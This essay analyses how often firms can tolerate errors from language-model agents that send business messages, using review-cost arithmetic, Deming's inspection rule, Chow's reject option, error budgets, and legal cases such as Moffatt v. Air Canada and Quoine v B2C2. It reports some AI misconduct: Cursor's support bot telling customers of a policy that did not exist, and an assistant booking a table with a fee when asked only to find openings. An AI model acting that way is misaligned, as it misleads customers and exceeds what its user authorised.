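# How many errors firms accept when language-model agents write their business messages, and why firms differ

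## When it pays to have a person check a message

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to take actions without a person doing each step. Firms let agents answer customers, write quotes, confirm orders and sometimes accept offers. Much of this writing has no legal weight, but a quote may be an offer that the customer can accept, a chat reply may promise a refund, and an email may end a supply agreement or misdescribe the firm's terms. A contract-relevant message is any message that can create, change, end or misstate a legal obligation of the firm.

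Agents get some business messages wrong, as employees do. A firm can use pre-send review, in which a person approves each message before it is sent, or let the agent send messages without review and pay for the errors. The firm can work out which is cheaper if it knows roughly how often the agent makes errors, what an error costs and what a check costs.

Errors differ in their consequences and in how easily a reviewer can spot them. A wrong fact, such as last year's opening hours, usually requires only an apology. A wrong price or date is more serious because the customer may hold the firm to it or may already have acted on it. An unauthorised promise is a discount, refund or warranty that the agent grants without anyone at the firm approving it. A message sent to the wrong recipient can disclose one customer's terms to another, even if the text itself is correct. A missed condition is probably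 the hardest error for a reviewer to see because it is an omission, such as a quote without "subject to availability" or an acceptance that doesn't address the buyer's payment terms.

### The break-even error rate

The calculation uses four quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of messages containing an error that would cause a loss if sent. The loss per error, L, is the average cost of one such error, including refunds, disputes, repair work and lost business. The review cost, c, is the cost of having a person check one message. The catch rate, d, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.

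If the agent sends everything unreviewed, the firm loses p × L per message on average. If a person reviews everything, the firm pays c for each message and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which come to p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

The two policies therefore cost the same when the error rate is c/(dL), the break-even rate. Above that rate, reviewing every message of that kind is cheaper than reviewing none.

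Suppose a check costs $4, for about five minutes of work by an employee who costs the firm $48 an hour, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

| Loss per error | Break-even error rate | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 1 message in 10 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 1 message in 1,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.001% | 1 message in 100,000 |

These figures are illustrative, and real error and catch rates vary widely by task. But with the same agent and reviewer, the tolerable error rate is 10,000 times lower for a message that risks a $500,000 contract than for one that risks a $50 refund.

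Suppose a firm sends 1,000 messages with an error rate of 2%. At $50 per error, sending them all unreviewed costs 20 × $50 = $1,000. Reviewing them costs $4,000 in wages plus $200 for the four errors the reviewer misses, or $4,200 in total. At $5,000 per error, review is cheaper, costing $24,000 against $100,000 without it. At $500,000 per error, review cuts the expected loss from $10 million to $2 million, but that is still disastrous. The break-even rate shows only whether review is cheaper than no review, not whether the firm can afford the remaining loss. A firm facing errors that expensive needs a better agent, a better reviewer or a person to write the messages.

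If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the break-even rate for $5,000 errors doubles to 0.2%, because each check prevents fewer errors for the same money. The messages are as dangerous as before, though a firm might misread the higher break-even rate as permission to send more of them unreviewed.

One message can also go wrong in several ways. The benefit of review is then the sum of p × d × L over the kinds of error, and rare kinds can account for most of it. Suppose 2% of replies contain a minor factual slip that costs $20, and 0.05% contain an unauthorised promise that costs $10,000. If reviewers catch 80% of both, checking for slips is worth 32 cents a message and checking for promises is worth $4. A firm that only counted errors would find forty slips for every promise and conclude that slips were the bigger problem.

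### Deming's all-or-none rule

The best-known form of this calculation comes from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming's work on factory inspection. In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) considers a manufacturer that receives parts from a supplier, some of them defective. Inspecting a part costs k1. Letting a defective part through costs k2, the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting the finished product. The cheapest policy is to inspect no parts if the defective share is below k1/k2, and every part if it is above.

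When a firm picks items to inspect at random, each extra inspection changes the expected cost by the same amount. The firm therefore has no reason to inspect only some items. It should inspect all of them if each inspection lowers the expected cost, and none if each raises it. This holds even if the inspector makes mistakes, as long as they are independent from one item to the next, so the formula can include a catch rate without changing the result.

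One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge thought this was the careful choice. Replacing a defective circuit later cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was about 1.5 in 10,000. Each test therefore lost 29.6 cents on average, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits, which was almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

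William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company in New York supplied another example, which is closer to business messages. In one section of a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking broke even at 1 error in 2,000 transactions. The section made at least 1 error in 1,000, so Deming advised checking every transaction.

His formula has no catch rate, though in the same passage he reports that people who check paperwork may find only half the errors, or two in three at best. With his lower figure, the fuller formula gives a break-even rate of $0.25/(0.5 × $500), or 1 in 1,000. That is the bank's own error rate, so checking no longer saves money. If checkers catch two errors in three, checking still pays, but narrowly. Deming did not draw this conclusion, but he distrusted ordinary checking enough to recommend that, for critical work, two people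 do the job separately from the same clean copy and a machine compare the results. If their errors are independent, two workers who each err once in 1,000 times should both err on the same item about once in a million, and make the identical mistake even less often. Two runs of one language model on the same question do not meet that condition, because the model may well repeat its mistake.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the assumptions behind the all-or-none rule:

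- The firm is dealing with a single kind of part.
- It tests the final product before the product leaves.
- A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does.
- Replacement parts are at hand.

The second and third assumptions fit messages poorly. A factory finds its bad circuits at the end of the line, while it still has the television. A firm that emails a wrong price may learn of it from the customer or the customer's lawyer, or may never learn of it. Deming recognized that once a product reaches the buyer, repair is only a small part of the cost, and that the business lost when a dissatisfied buyer leaves or talks others out of buying may be enormous and is impossible to estimate. L is therefore both the least certain number in the formula and the one that affects the answer most.

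The rule also needs a stable error rate. Deming would let a firm stop inspecting only if it had grounds to believe that even its worst deliveries fall below break-even. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. An agent's error rate can change overnight when its vendor replaces the underlying model or an employee edits its instructions. For erratic quality, Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini that depend on the ratio of the cost of a defect to the cost of a check. If a defect costs less than 10 times as much as a check, the firm inspects nothing. If it costs 1,000 times as much or more, the firm inspects everything. In between, the firm tests 200 items from the batch and screens the rest only if it finds a bad one. With a $4 check, and leaving the catch rate aside, a firm would sample when an error costs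 between $40 and $4,000. The procedure suits messages that can wait in a batch, such as renewal notices, but not chat replies.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

All-or-none inspection treats every item of a kind alike. A firm that can tell its risky messages from its safe ones can do better. The theory for this comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow, then at IBM, set it out in a 1970 paper that built on a rule he derived in 1957 (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977).

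Chow's machine estimates, for each scanned character, the probability that it is an A, a B and so on. If the highest probability is at least 1 − t, the machine accepts that answer. Otherwise it rejects the case and passes it on, for example for a rescan or manual inspection. The threshold t depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct answer. If a correct answer costs nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For messages checked by a reviewer who misses some errors, the same reasoning gives a threshold of c/(dL), which is the break-even error rate applied to one message at a time.

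Reviewing only the doubtful messages can save a lot of money. For 1,000 messages with two expected errors, a loss of $5,000 per error, and the same $4 check and 80% catch rate, reviewing nothing costs $10,000 and reviewing everything costs $6,000. If the agent's own risk estimates put 1.9 of the two expected errors into a group of 100 doubtful messages, reviewing only that group costs $2,800, made up of $400 in wages, $1,900 for errors the reviewer misses and $500 for errors among the other 900. With weaker estimates, the advantage over reviewing everything disappears. If the doubtful group held only one of the two expected errors, the other 900 messages would each carry a risk of about 0.11%, above the 0.1% threshold, so they would need review too.

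Chow also proved that the share of cases ending in an error never exceeds the threshold t, and that each additional rejection prevents t errors on average. As a firm lowers the threshold, each further rejection therefore prevents fewer errors. At a threshold of 0.1%, removing one more error takes about 1,000 more rejections, nearly all of them of answers that were right.

These results assume that the machine has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are usually unknown in real problems, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimates contain errors. The latter proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. But the rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive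 Classification* (2020) observes that it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. With a rejection cost of 0.2, for example, a machine should answer whether its confidence is 88% or 96%. This helps most where errors are cheap, because judging whether a message's risk is above or below 10% is manageable. Telling a 0.0005% risk from a 0.002% risk, as $500,000 errors would require, is much harder, and no firm will have enough past errors of that kind to check whether its agent can do it.

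Chow also assumed that every error costs the same. The version in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) drops this assumption and rejects a case when its expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting it. This version suits contract-relevant messages better, because a message about a large contract can justify a check at a lower level of doubt than a message about opening hours.

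### Putting a price on an error

Zellinger and Thomson (July 2025) proposed comparing language models by their total cost in dollars. Engineers usually plot accuracy against running cost, which doesn't settle whether a cheap, error-prone model is better than an expensive, accurate one. In the proposed method, the user sets a price of error for each wrong answer, a price for each unit of waiting time, and a price of abstention for each time the model declines to answer. These are weighted by how often they occur and added to the running cost, and the best model is the one with the lowest total. The price of error is the same as L, and when a declined question goes to an employee, the price of abstention is close to c.

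They put the price of an error in medical diagnosis at between $100 and $1,000. Even $1,000 looks low for medicine, and makes sense only as an average over many wrong answers, most of which presumably do little harm. At $1,000 per error, a $4 check that catches 80% of errors would break even at an error rate of 0.5%.

To test the framework, they ran six models, all since superseded, on difficult mathematics questions. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. These were the better buy once an error cost more than one cent, according to the paper's abstract, or 20 cents, according to its detailed results. Even 20 cents is very little, since an employee paid just $2.40 an hour earns that much in the five minutes it might take to redo a task. Mathematics questions are very different from customer emails,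 but the comparison depends mainly on the wide gap between wages and the price of running a model, so a firm should generally buy the more accurate agent before it cuts back on review.

The same experiments bear on Chow's rule. Zellinger and Thomson also tested pairs of models in which a small model answers when confident and otherwise passes the question to a large one. Llama 3.1 405B worked best as the first model. It was less accurate on its own than another candidate but better at detecting its own wrong answers. For an agent backed by a human reviewer, this ability may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

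The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, observes that error-prone AI still helps if verifying its output is faster than doing the work oneself. For example, finding a product that fits a list of specifications is slow, but confirming that a given product fits is quick. Some contract-relevant messages are also quick to check, such as an order confirmation that a clerk can compare with the order. But if a reviewer must reread the whole correspondence to be sure that a settlement offer omits nothing, the check may take as long as writing the offer. In that case c is as high as the cost of a human draft, and the agent saves nothing unless the firm sends its messages unreviewed.

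### Near-zero targets and loss budgets

Few firms calculate a break-even rate for each kind of message. Instead, they generally set either a near-zero target or a loss budget. A firm with a near-zero target tries to prevent every error, almost regardless of cost, while a firm with a loss budget plans for a certain amount of error or loss and accepts it as a cost of doing business. The textbook chapter *Cost Management Through A Quality Management Systems* makes the same distinction in accounting terms, between the zero-defects approach and minimising the total cost of quality.

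"Zero defects" began as a slogan in the American missile industry of the early 1960s. Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola started in the 1980s, set a target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. This figure assumes that a process's limits lie six standard deviations from its average, with an allowance of 1.5 for drift. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, 3.4 per million is the break-even rate only if an error costs about $1.5 million. Such a target is therefore far stricter than average cost can justify for most business messages. A firm might still want one if it cannot estimate L, or if it fears that any error rate it tolerates will rise.

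Deming's views do not fully support either side. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) he called it a great mistake to set a goal that is unattainable or too costly to attain, and Management And Accounting Web's summary of his 1993 book lists "zero defects" among the wrong answers to how to achieve quality. He thought such slogans shifted management's responsibility on to workers who had no means of meeting them. Yet he also criticised Western managers for improving quality only as far as the visible figures could justify, and he praised Japanese firms for going further. He objected to demanding perfection from a process that cannot deliver it. A modern example would be telling employees to let no agent error through while giving them thirty seconds per message.

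The clearest loss budgets come from software. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping its services running, describes how product managers set a target for each service, such as 99.999% of queries succeeding in a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers may release new features, each of which risks new faults, until the budget runs out. Then releases stop and the engineers work on reliability.

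The size of the error budget depends on what greater reliability is worth and what it costs. For a service that earns $1 million, raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the work is worth doing only if it costs less. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because exceeding it takes effort that could go into new features. A firm could manage an agent in the same way. If the agent sends 40,000 routine messages a month and each error costs $50, the firm might budget for 200 errors a month, or $10,000. If sampling suggests that the agent has made 200 errors by the middle of the month, the firm goes back to having people check messages before they are sent until someone finds the cause.

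Google's engineers treat some failures as more serious than others, though. In the chapter's example, if a fault stopped profile pictures from loading, they would fix it while the service ran. If a fault showed a user's private contacts to somebody else, they would consider it appropriate to shut the service down, because exposing private data could destroy users' trust.

### What an average leaves out

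The break-even rule assumes that a firm cares only about its average loss. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, it breaks even when the average loss without it is $5 per message. A 10% chance of losing $50 and a 0.001% chance of losing $500,000 both meet that condition. Over 100,000 messages, the first risk produces around 10,000 losses, and their total will almost certainly be within $15,000 of $500,000, so a finance department can forecast it. The second produces one $500,000 loss on average. If errors are independent, there is a 37% chance of no losses and a 26% chance of two or more, which would total at least $1 million.

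Agents can widen the spread of possible losses because their errors need not be independent. A clerk who misreads a price list misquotes to a few customers before a colleague notices, while an agent with the wrong list misquotes to everyone who writes that day. A large company might absorb the losses in either case, but the agent's errors could bankrupt a small one, so its owners would have good reason to pay for review even at an error rate well below break-even.

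## Air Canada and Cursor: who pays when an automated message is wrong

The cost of a wrong message depends partly on whether the firm has to honour it. Air Canada had to honour one after a dispute over two plane tickets, and the case has become the standard example of a company being held responsible for what its chatbot says.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's actual policy, which the reply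 linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still writing to the airline in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but offered Moffatt a $200 coupon instead of the refund. Moffatt did not accept the coupon, and the claim went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

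Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. The customer must show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

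Air Canada also denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots, but gave no reason. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

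He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement price with taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted clause would have protected it. Air Canada also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot was probably an older, scripted system rather than a language model. A firm that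 could show regular testing and a low error rate would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care.

### A policy that Cursor did not have

Cursor is an AI code editor made by Anysphere. In April 2025 some users found that the program logged them out whenever they switched devices. One of them contacted support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot. According to Fortune, the email said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but Cursor had no such policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

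The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Other customers believed the policy was real and called it "asinine". Many threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some did so before the company corrected the error three hours later, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Some customers also complained that the company had let a bot pass for a person.

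Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, confirmed the error on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He said customers were free to use Cursor on several machines and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". On Hacker News he added that Cursor had refunded the user and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The logouts came from a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations finish in the wrong order, and Cursor had fixed it.

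Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer more than the airline meant to give, while Cursor's bot denied customers something they already had. Customers have a reason to hold a firm to an unexpected promise, but they are more likely to leave over an unexpected restriction, and no tribunal will calculate what the firm loses when they do. A firm that checked its agent's messages only for overgenerous promises would therefore miss errors like Cursor's.

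Cursor continued to use automated support after the episode. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was worth $29 billion and AI was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets. Wrong answers are less risky in internal support, because they are unlikely to lead customers to cancel their subscriptions.

### When an automated message binds the sender

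Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, so he did not have to show that the chatbot had made a contract. Under that claim, a customer can recover losses from relying on a false statement, but the firm can defend itself by showing that it took care. If the message is instead an offer that the customer accepts, or an acceptance of the customer's offer, the firm must perform or pay damages, and having taken care is generally no defence.

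In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to make contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing that step at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves it to other law to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

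The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, is more explicit. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract, as can a program and a person, even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Its rule on errors protects only individuals. Suppose a customer using a firm's ordering program types 100 lamps instead of 10, and the program offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer can cancel by telling the firm promptly, returning the lamps as instructed and not using them. If the firm's program makes the error, the firm has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

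Whether an action is attributable to the firm depends partly on authority. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal has expressly or impliedly permitted. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Software is not a legal person, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. Baker McKenzie expects the analysis to focus on the access and instructions a firm gave its software agent and on how it presented that agent to customers.

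If courts follow the analogy, a hidden instruction such as "never promise a refund" will do little to protect the firm, because the customer cannot see it. A firm that puts an agent on its support page invites customers to believe what the agent writes about refunds, but not about matters far outside customer support, such as the sale of the firm's offices.

The newest international text on these questions is the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The United Nations' trade law commission adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The commission published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both systems that always give the same output for the same input and systems whose output can vary, as a language model's can.

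Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Business partners can agree on a procedure for attributing automated messages. Otherwise, a message is attributed to whoever uses the system to send such messages, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other side may not rely on a message if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

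The exception would not have helped Air Canada, since Moffatt had no reason to doubt a 90-day refund window. It would probably help a firm whose agent offered a $40,000 machine for $40. Firms with a loss budget could have trouble meeting its first condition, because a firm that plans for 200 wrong messages a month can hardly say it didn't expect errors. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect an offer of a $40,000 machine for $40.

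### Trades at 250 times the market price

The most detailed judgment on mistakes between two machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of its market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. It placed them with a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders in the market for the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin. The existing orders dwindled over the next six days.

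B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set the firm's prices from the orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had written nearly all of the software. He included a fallback price so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders, and set it at 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which eventually was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

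Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake. For this argument to succeed under Singapore law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, such as the price, rather than the circumstances in which someone agreed to it, and the other party must have known about the mistake. If the other party only should have known, courts can still set the contract aside on grounds of fairness, but only if that party behaved unconscionably.

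Two earlier cases show why it matters whether a mistake is in a term of the contract. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case, a website offered printers worth S$3,854 for S$66. The contracts were void because the mistake was in the price and the buyers knew it. In a 2008 English case, Statoil settled a claim over a ship's delay for a sum that an employee had worked out from the wrong unloading date. An employee on the other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was only a reason for agreeing to the sum, not a term of the deal. An agent that drafts settlement offers could easily make the same mistake.

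In Quoine's case, the majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract. In case that was wrong, it also considered what B2C2 had known. No person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. They looked to the programmer, Boonen, because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether he had written the software when he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They also counted anything that he or others running the software learned before the trades.

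Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and thought such a trade unlikely. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests he had not set the price to exploit a fault. The trades stood, and the court left damages for a later hearing.

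Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Any trader here would have seen at once that something had broken, as Boonen did. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why using them should bind people to a result that no one could have intended. He also thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet, since a programmer would have to know in advance that only a mistake could lead to the trade.

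The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model because, when an agent makes up a price during a negotiation, there may be no programmer whose state of mind explains it. A court might instead consider the state of mind of the employees who wrote the agent's instructions or monitored its messages, but *Quoine* doesn't settle this. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

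For a firm whose agent quotes too low, a human buyer is probably safer than an automated one. A person who sees a printer at a fiftieth of its usual price knows that something is wrong, and that knowledge can release the seller from the contract. If the buyer's software accepts the quote at night, there may be nobody who knew. With either kind of buyer, the law offers little help with plausible errors, such as a quote that is 8% too low or a delivery date a week too early, because the buyer has no reason to suspect them. A reviewer has little reason to suspect them either, so the errors most likely to get past a reviewer are also among the hardest to undo in court.

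### Courts and regulators in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2026 Baker McKenzie found that few American laws or court decisions explicitly mentioned AI agents. The early test case it describes is about computer access rather than contracts. A large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that logged in to customers' accounts, and won a preliminary order to stop it even though the customers had given permission. The order is on hold pending an appeal. Firms must therefore rely mostly on older law, such as *Quoine* and the electronic transactions statutes, to predict the outcome of a contract dispute.

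A 2025 California law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the other side was partly at fault. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would probably fail at the outset in California.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers that companies will need detailed logs showing who authorised a task and within what limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming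 a Corporate Alibi*, points out that Ferguson was describing how he intends to enforce the law, and that no new rule, statute or court ruling supports his position.

Despite Ferguson's remarks, the FTC will not necessarily treat every wrong reply as deception. A policy statement it proposed in July 2026 distinguishes deliberately steering an AI system's output from hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC is generally less concerned about inaccuracies caused by technical limits. Disclosure can reduce a company's liability if it is clear and prominent enough to change what customers expect. Cursor's new labels might not meet that standard, since Moffatt apparently knew that the replies came from a chatbot and the tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on them.

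Agents can also commit their users to costs the users never approved. Miriam Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant in such a case has a fair claim to the fee, since it cannot tell that the customer only wanted a list. The same error in a purchasing department could involve a much larger sum. Whether the firm could recover the money from the agent's vendor depends on their contract. In a crisis exercise that Vogel's organisation ran for executives, the mock company's vendor contracts did not address this.

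### What one wrong reply costs

Moffatt's $812.02, the best-known figure for the cost of a chatbot error, is a poor estimate of L. It is too high in one respect, because if the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt could have applied before flying and would probably have paid the bereavement price, $979.48 for both flights. The $650.88 in damages only reduced the airline's revenue to that amount. It would be a real loss to the airline only if the customer would otherwise have paid the full fare.

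The figure is too low in other respects, because it leaves out staff time. Air Canada's employees dealt with Moffatt's emails for months, and one of them represented the airline before the tribunal. If this took 20 hours at the $48 an hour assumed earlier, it cost $960, more than the damages. The airline could have avoided most of that, and the tribunal fees, by paying in February 2023 when its employee admitted the mistake.

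The cost of the news coverage to the airline is harder to estimate. Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info* is one example of American coverage of this Canadian small claim. Few people would have heard about the refund if the airline had paid it without a dispute.

The break-even calculation uses L, the average cost of all wrong replies, and most customers who receive one never go to a tribunal. Suppose a dispute like Moffatt's costs $1,772, counting the award and the 20 hours of work, and one wrong reply in 20 leads to such a dispute while the others cost nothing. L is then about $89. With a $4 check that catches 80% of errors, review breaks even at an error rate of 5.6%. Now suppose one wrong reply in 10,000 also leads to bad publicity that costs $1 million in bookings. This adds $100 to L and lowers the break-even rate to about 2.6%. More than half of L now comes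 from an event that the firm may never have experienced and whose cost it can only guess.

Cursor's refund was presumably trivial, but if 100 customers paying $20 a month left because of the email and would otherwise have stayed for a year, the company lost $24,000 in revenue. The three-hour delay before the correction may have mattered more than the email's wording. A firm that cannot prevent every such message can still reduce L by noticing complaints quickly and letting an employee correct the error at once.

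### Comparing agents with real employees

One objection to this concern is that firms already put up with bad answers from people. In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans*, the programmer Dan Luu made this case in 2015 and returned to it in 2023. Luu argues that sceptics compare AI with an ideal employee, whereas many service jobs are done by apathetic people in badly designed systems. Firms will also accept a worse service if it is much cheaper, as they did when they replaced receptionists with telephone menus, which Luu considers terrible.

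Luu's evidence is personal experience. Booking a jaw scan at a hospital took 32 steps. The hospital first tried to book a scan of the wrong body part, then refused to call Luu's dentist "for legal reasons", and later offered times that clashed with appointments in its own records. At a tyre shop, one employee said Luu didn't need an appointment, but the service manager then said one was necessary. When Luu brought the car in, the man at the desk wrote down about a third of the request, and the shop left one of the three jobs undone. Most readers will have had similar experiences, but such anecdotes cannot establish an error rate.

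The argument is strongest where the customer bears the loss from an error. If Luu had believed the first employee at the tyre shop, Luu would have wasted an hour driving there and back, and the shop would have lost almost nothing. Firms tolerate mistakes like that partly because they lose little from them. When a message binds the firm, the firm pays for the error, so its tolerance of rude or confused service is weak evidence of how many wrong quotes it would accept.

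Luu is still right about the comparison. Employees also misquote prices and promise refunds they shouldn't, and the firm often has to honour those promises too. Replacing an employee with an agent therefore saves money if the saving per message exceeds the agent's extra error rate multiplied by L. Suppose the agent saves $4 a message. If L is $50, its error rate can be up to 8 percentage points higher than the employee's. If L is $5,000, it can be only 0.08 points higher, so if the employee gets 0.5% of quotes wrong, the agent can get no more than 0.58% wrong. When errors are this expensive, the agent has to be about as accurate as the employee it replaces.

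That may not be a very high standard, because people make mistakes even in documents with legal force. The *Moffatt* ruling contains two addition errors. Rivers gives the total for the two tickets as $1,630.36, but the prices he lists add up to $1,640.36. He also gives the bereavement price of the outward flight as $474.23, but its components add up to $464.23. Both errors favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

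An agent's errors can still cost a firm more than the same errors from an employee, because written messages give customers proof. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Many of the mistakes Luu describes were spoken, and a customer who tries to hold a shop to something said on the phone has little proof.

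## Banks: planning for many small losses and guarding against a few large ones

Most firms have little idea what their employees' errors cost them, but supervisors require large banks to keep records of their losses. Those records, and two well-known errors at Citigroup, show how one firm can budget for losses from small mistakes while aiming for almost no large ones.

### How banks classify a wrong message

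Operational risk is the risk of losing money through failures of people, processes or systems, or through outside events such as fraud and floods. Banks treat it separately from the risk that borrowers don't repay or that market prices move against them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, divides operational losses into seven types. The *Standardised approach* chapter of its standards lists miscommunication, data-entry errors, missed deadlines and incomplete legal documents under one of these types, "execution, delivery and process management".

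Most errors in business correspondence belong in this category. A wrong price in a quote is usually a data-entry error, and a missing condition makes a legal document incomplete. But sending one client's terms to another is a breach of privacy, which the Committee puts under "clients, products and business practices", along with misleading a client about an investment. A bank that wanted to add up the losses caused by its messages would therefore have to search at least two categories.

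It would also miss most of the small errors. A bank may leave out losses of less than €20,000 after recoveries, and national supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for all but the smallest banks. The bank must count legal fees and the cost of correcting the error, but the Committee's list of costs does not include business lost when customers leave. If a bank overbills a client and refunds the money in the same accounting period, it has no operational loss to record.

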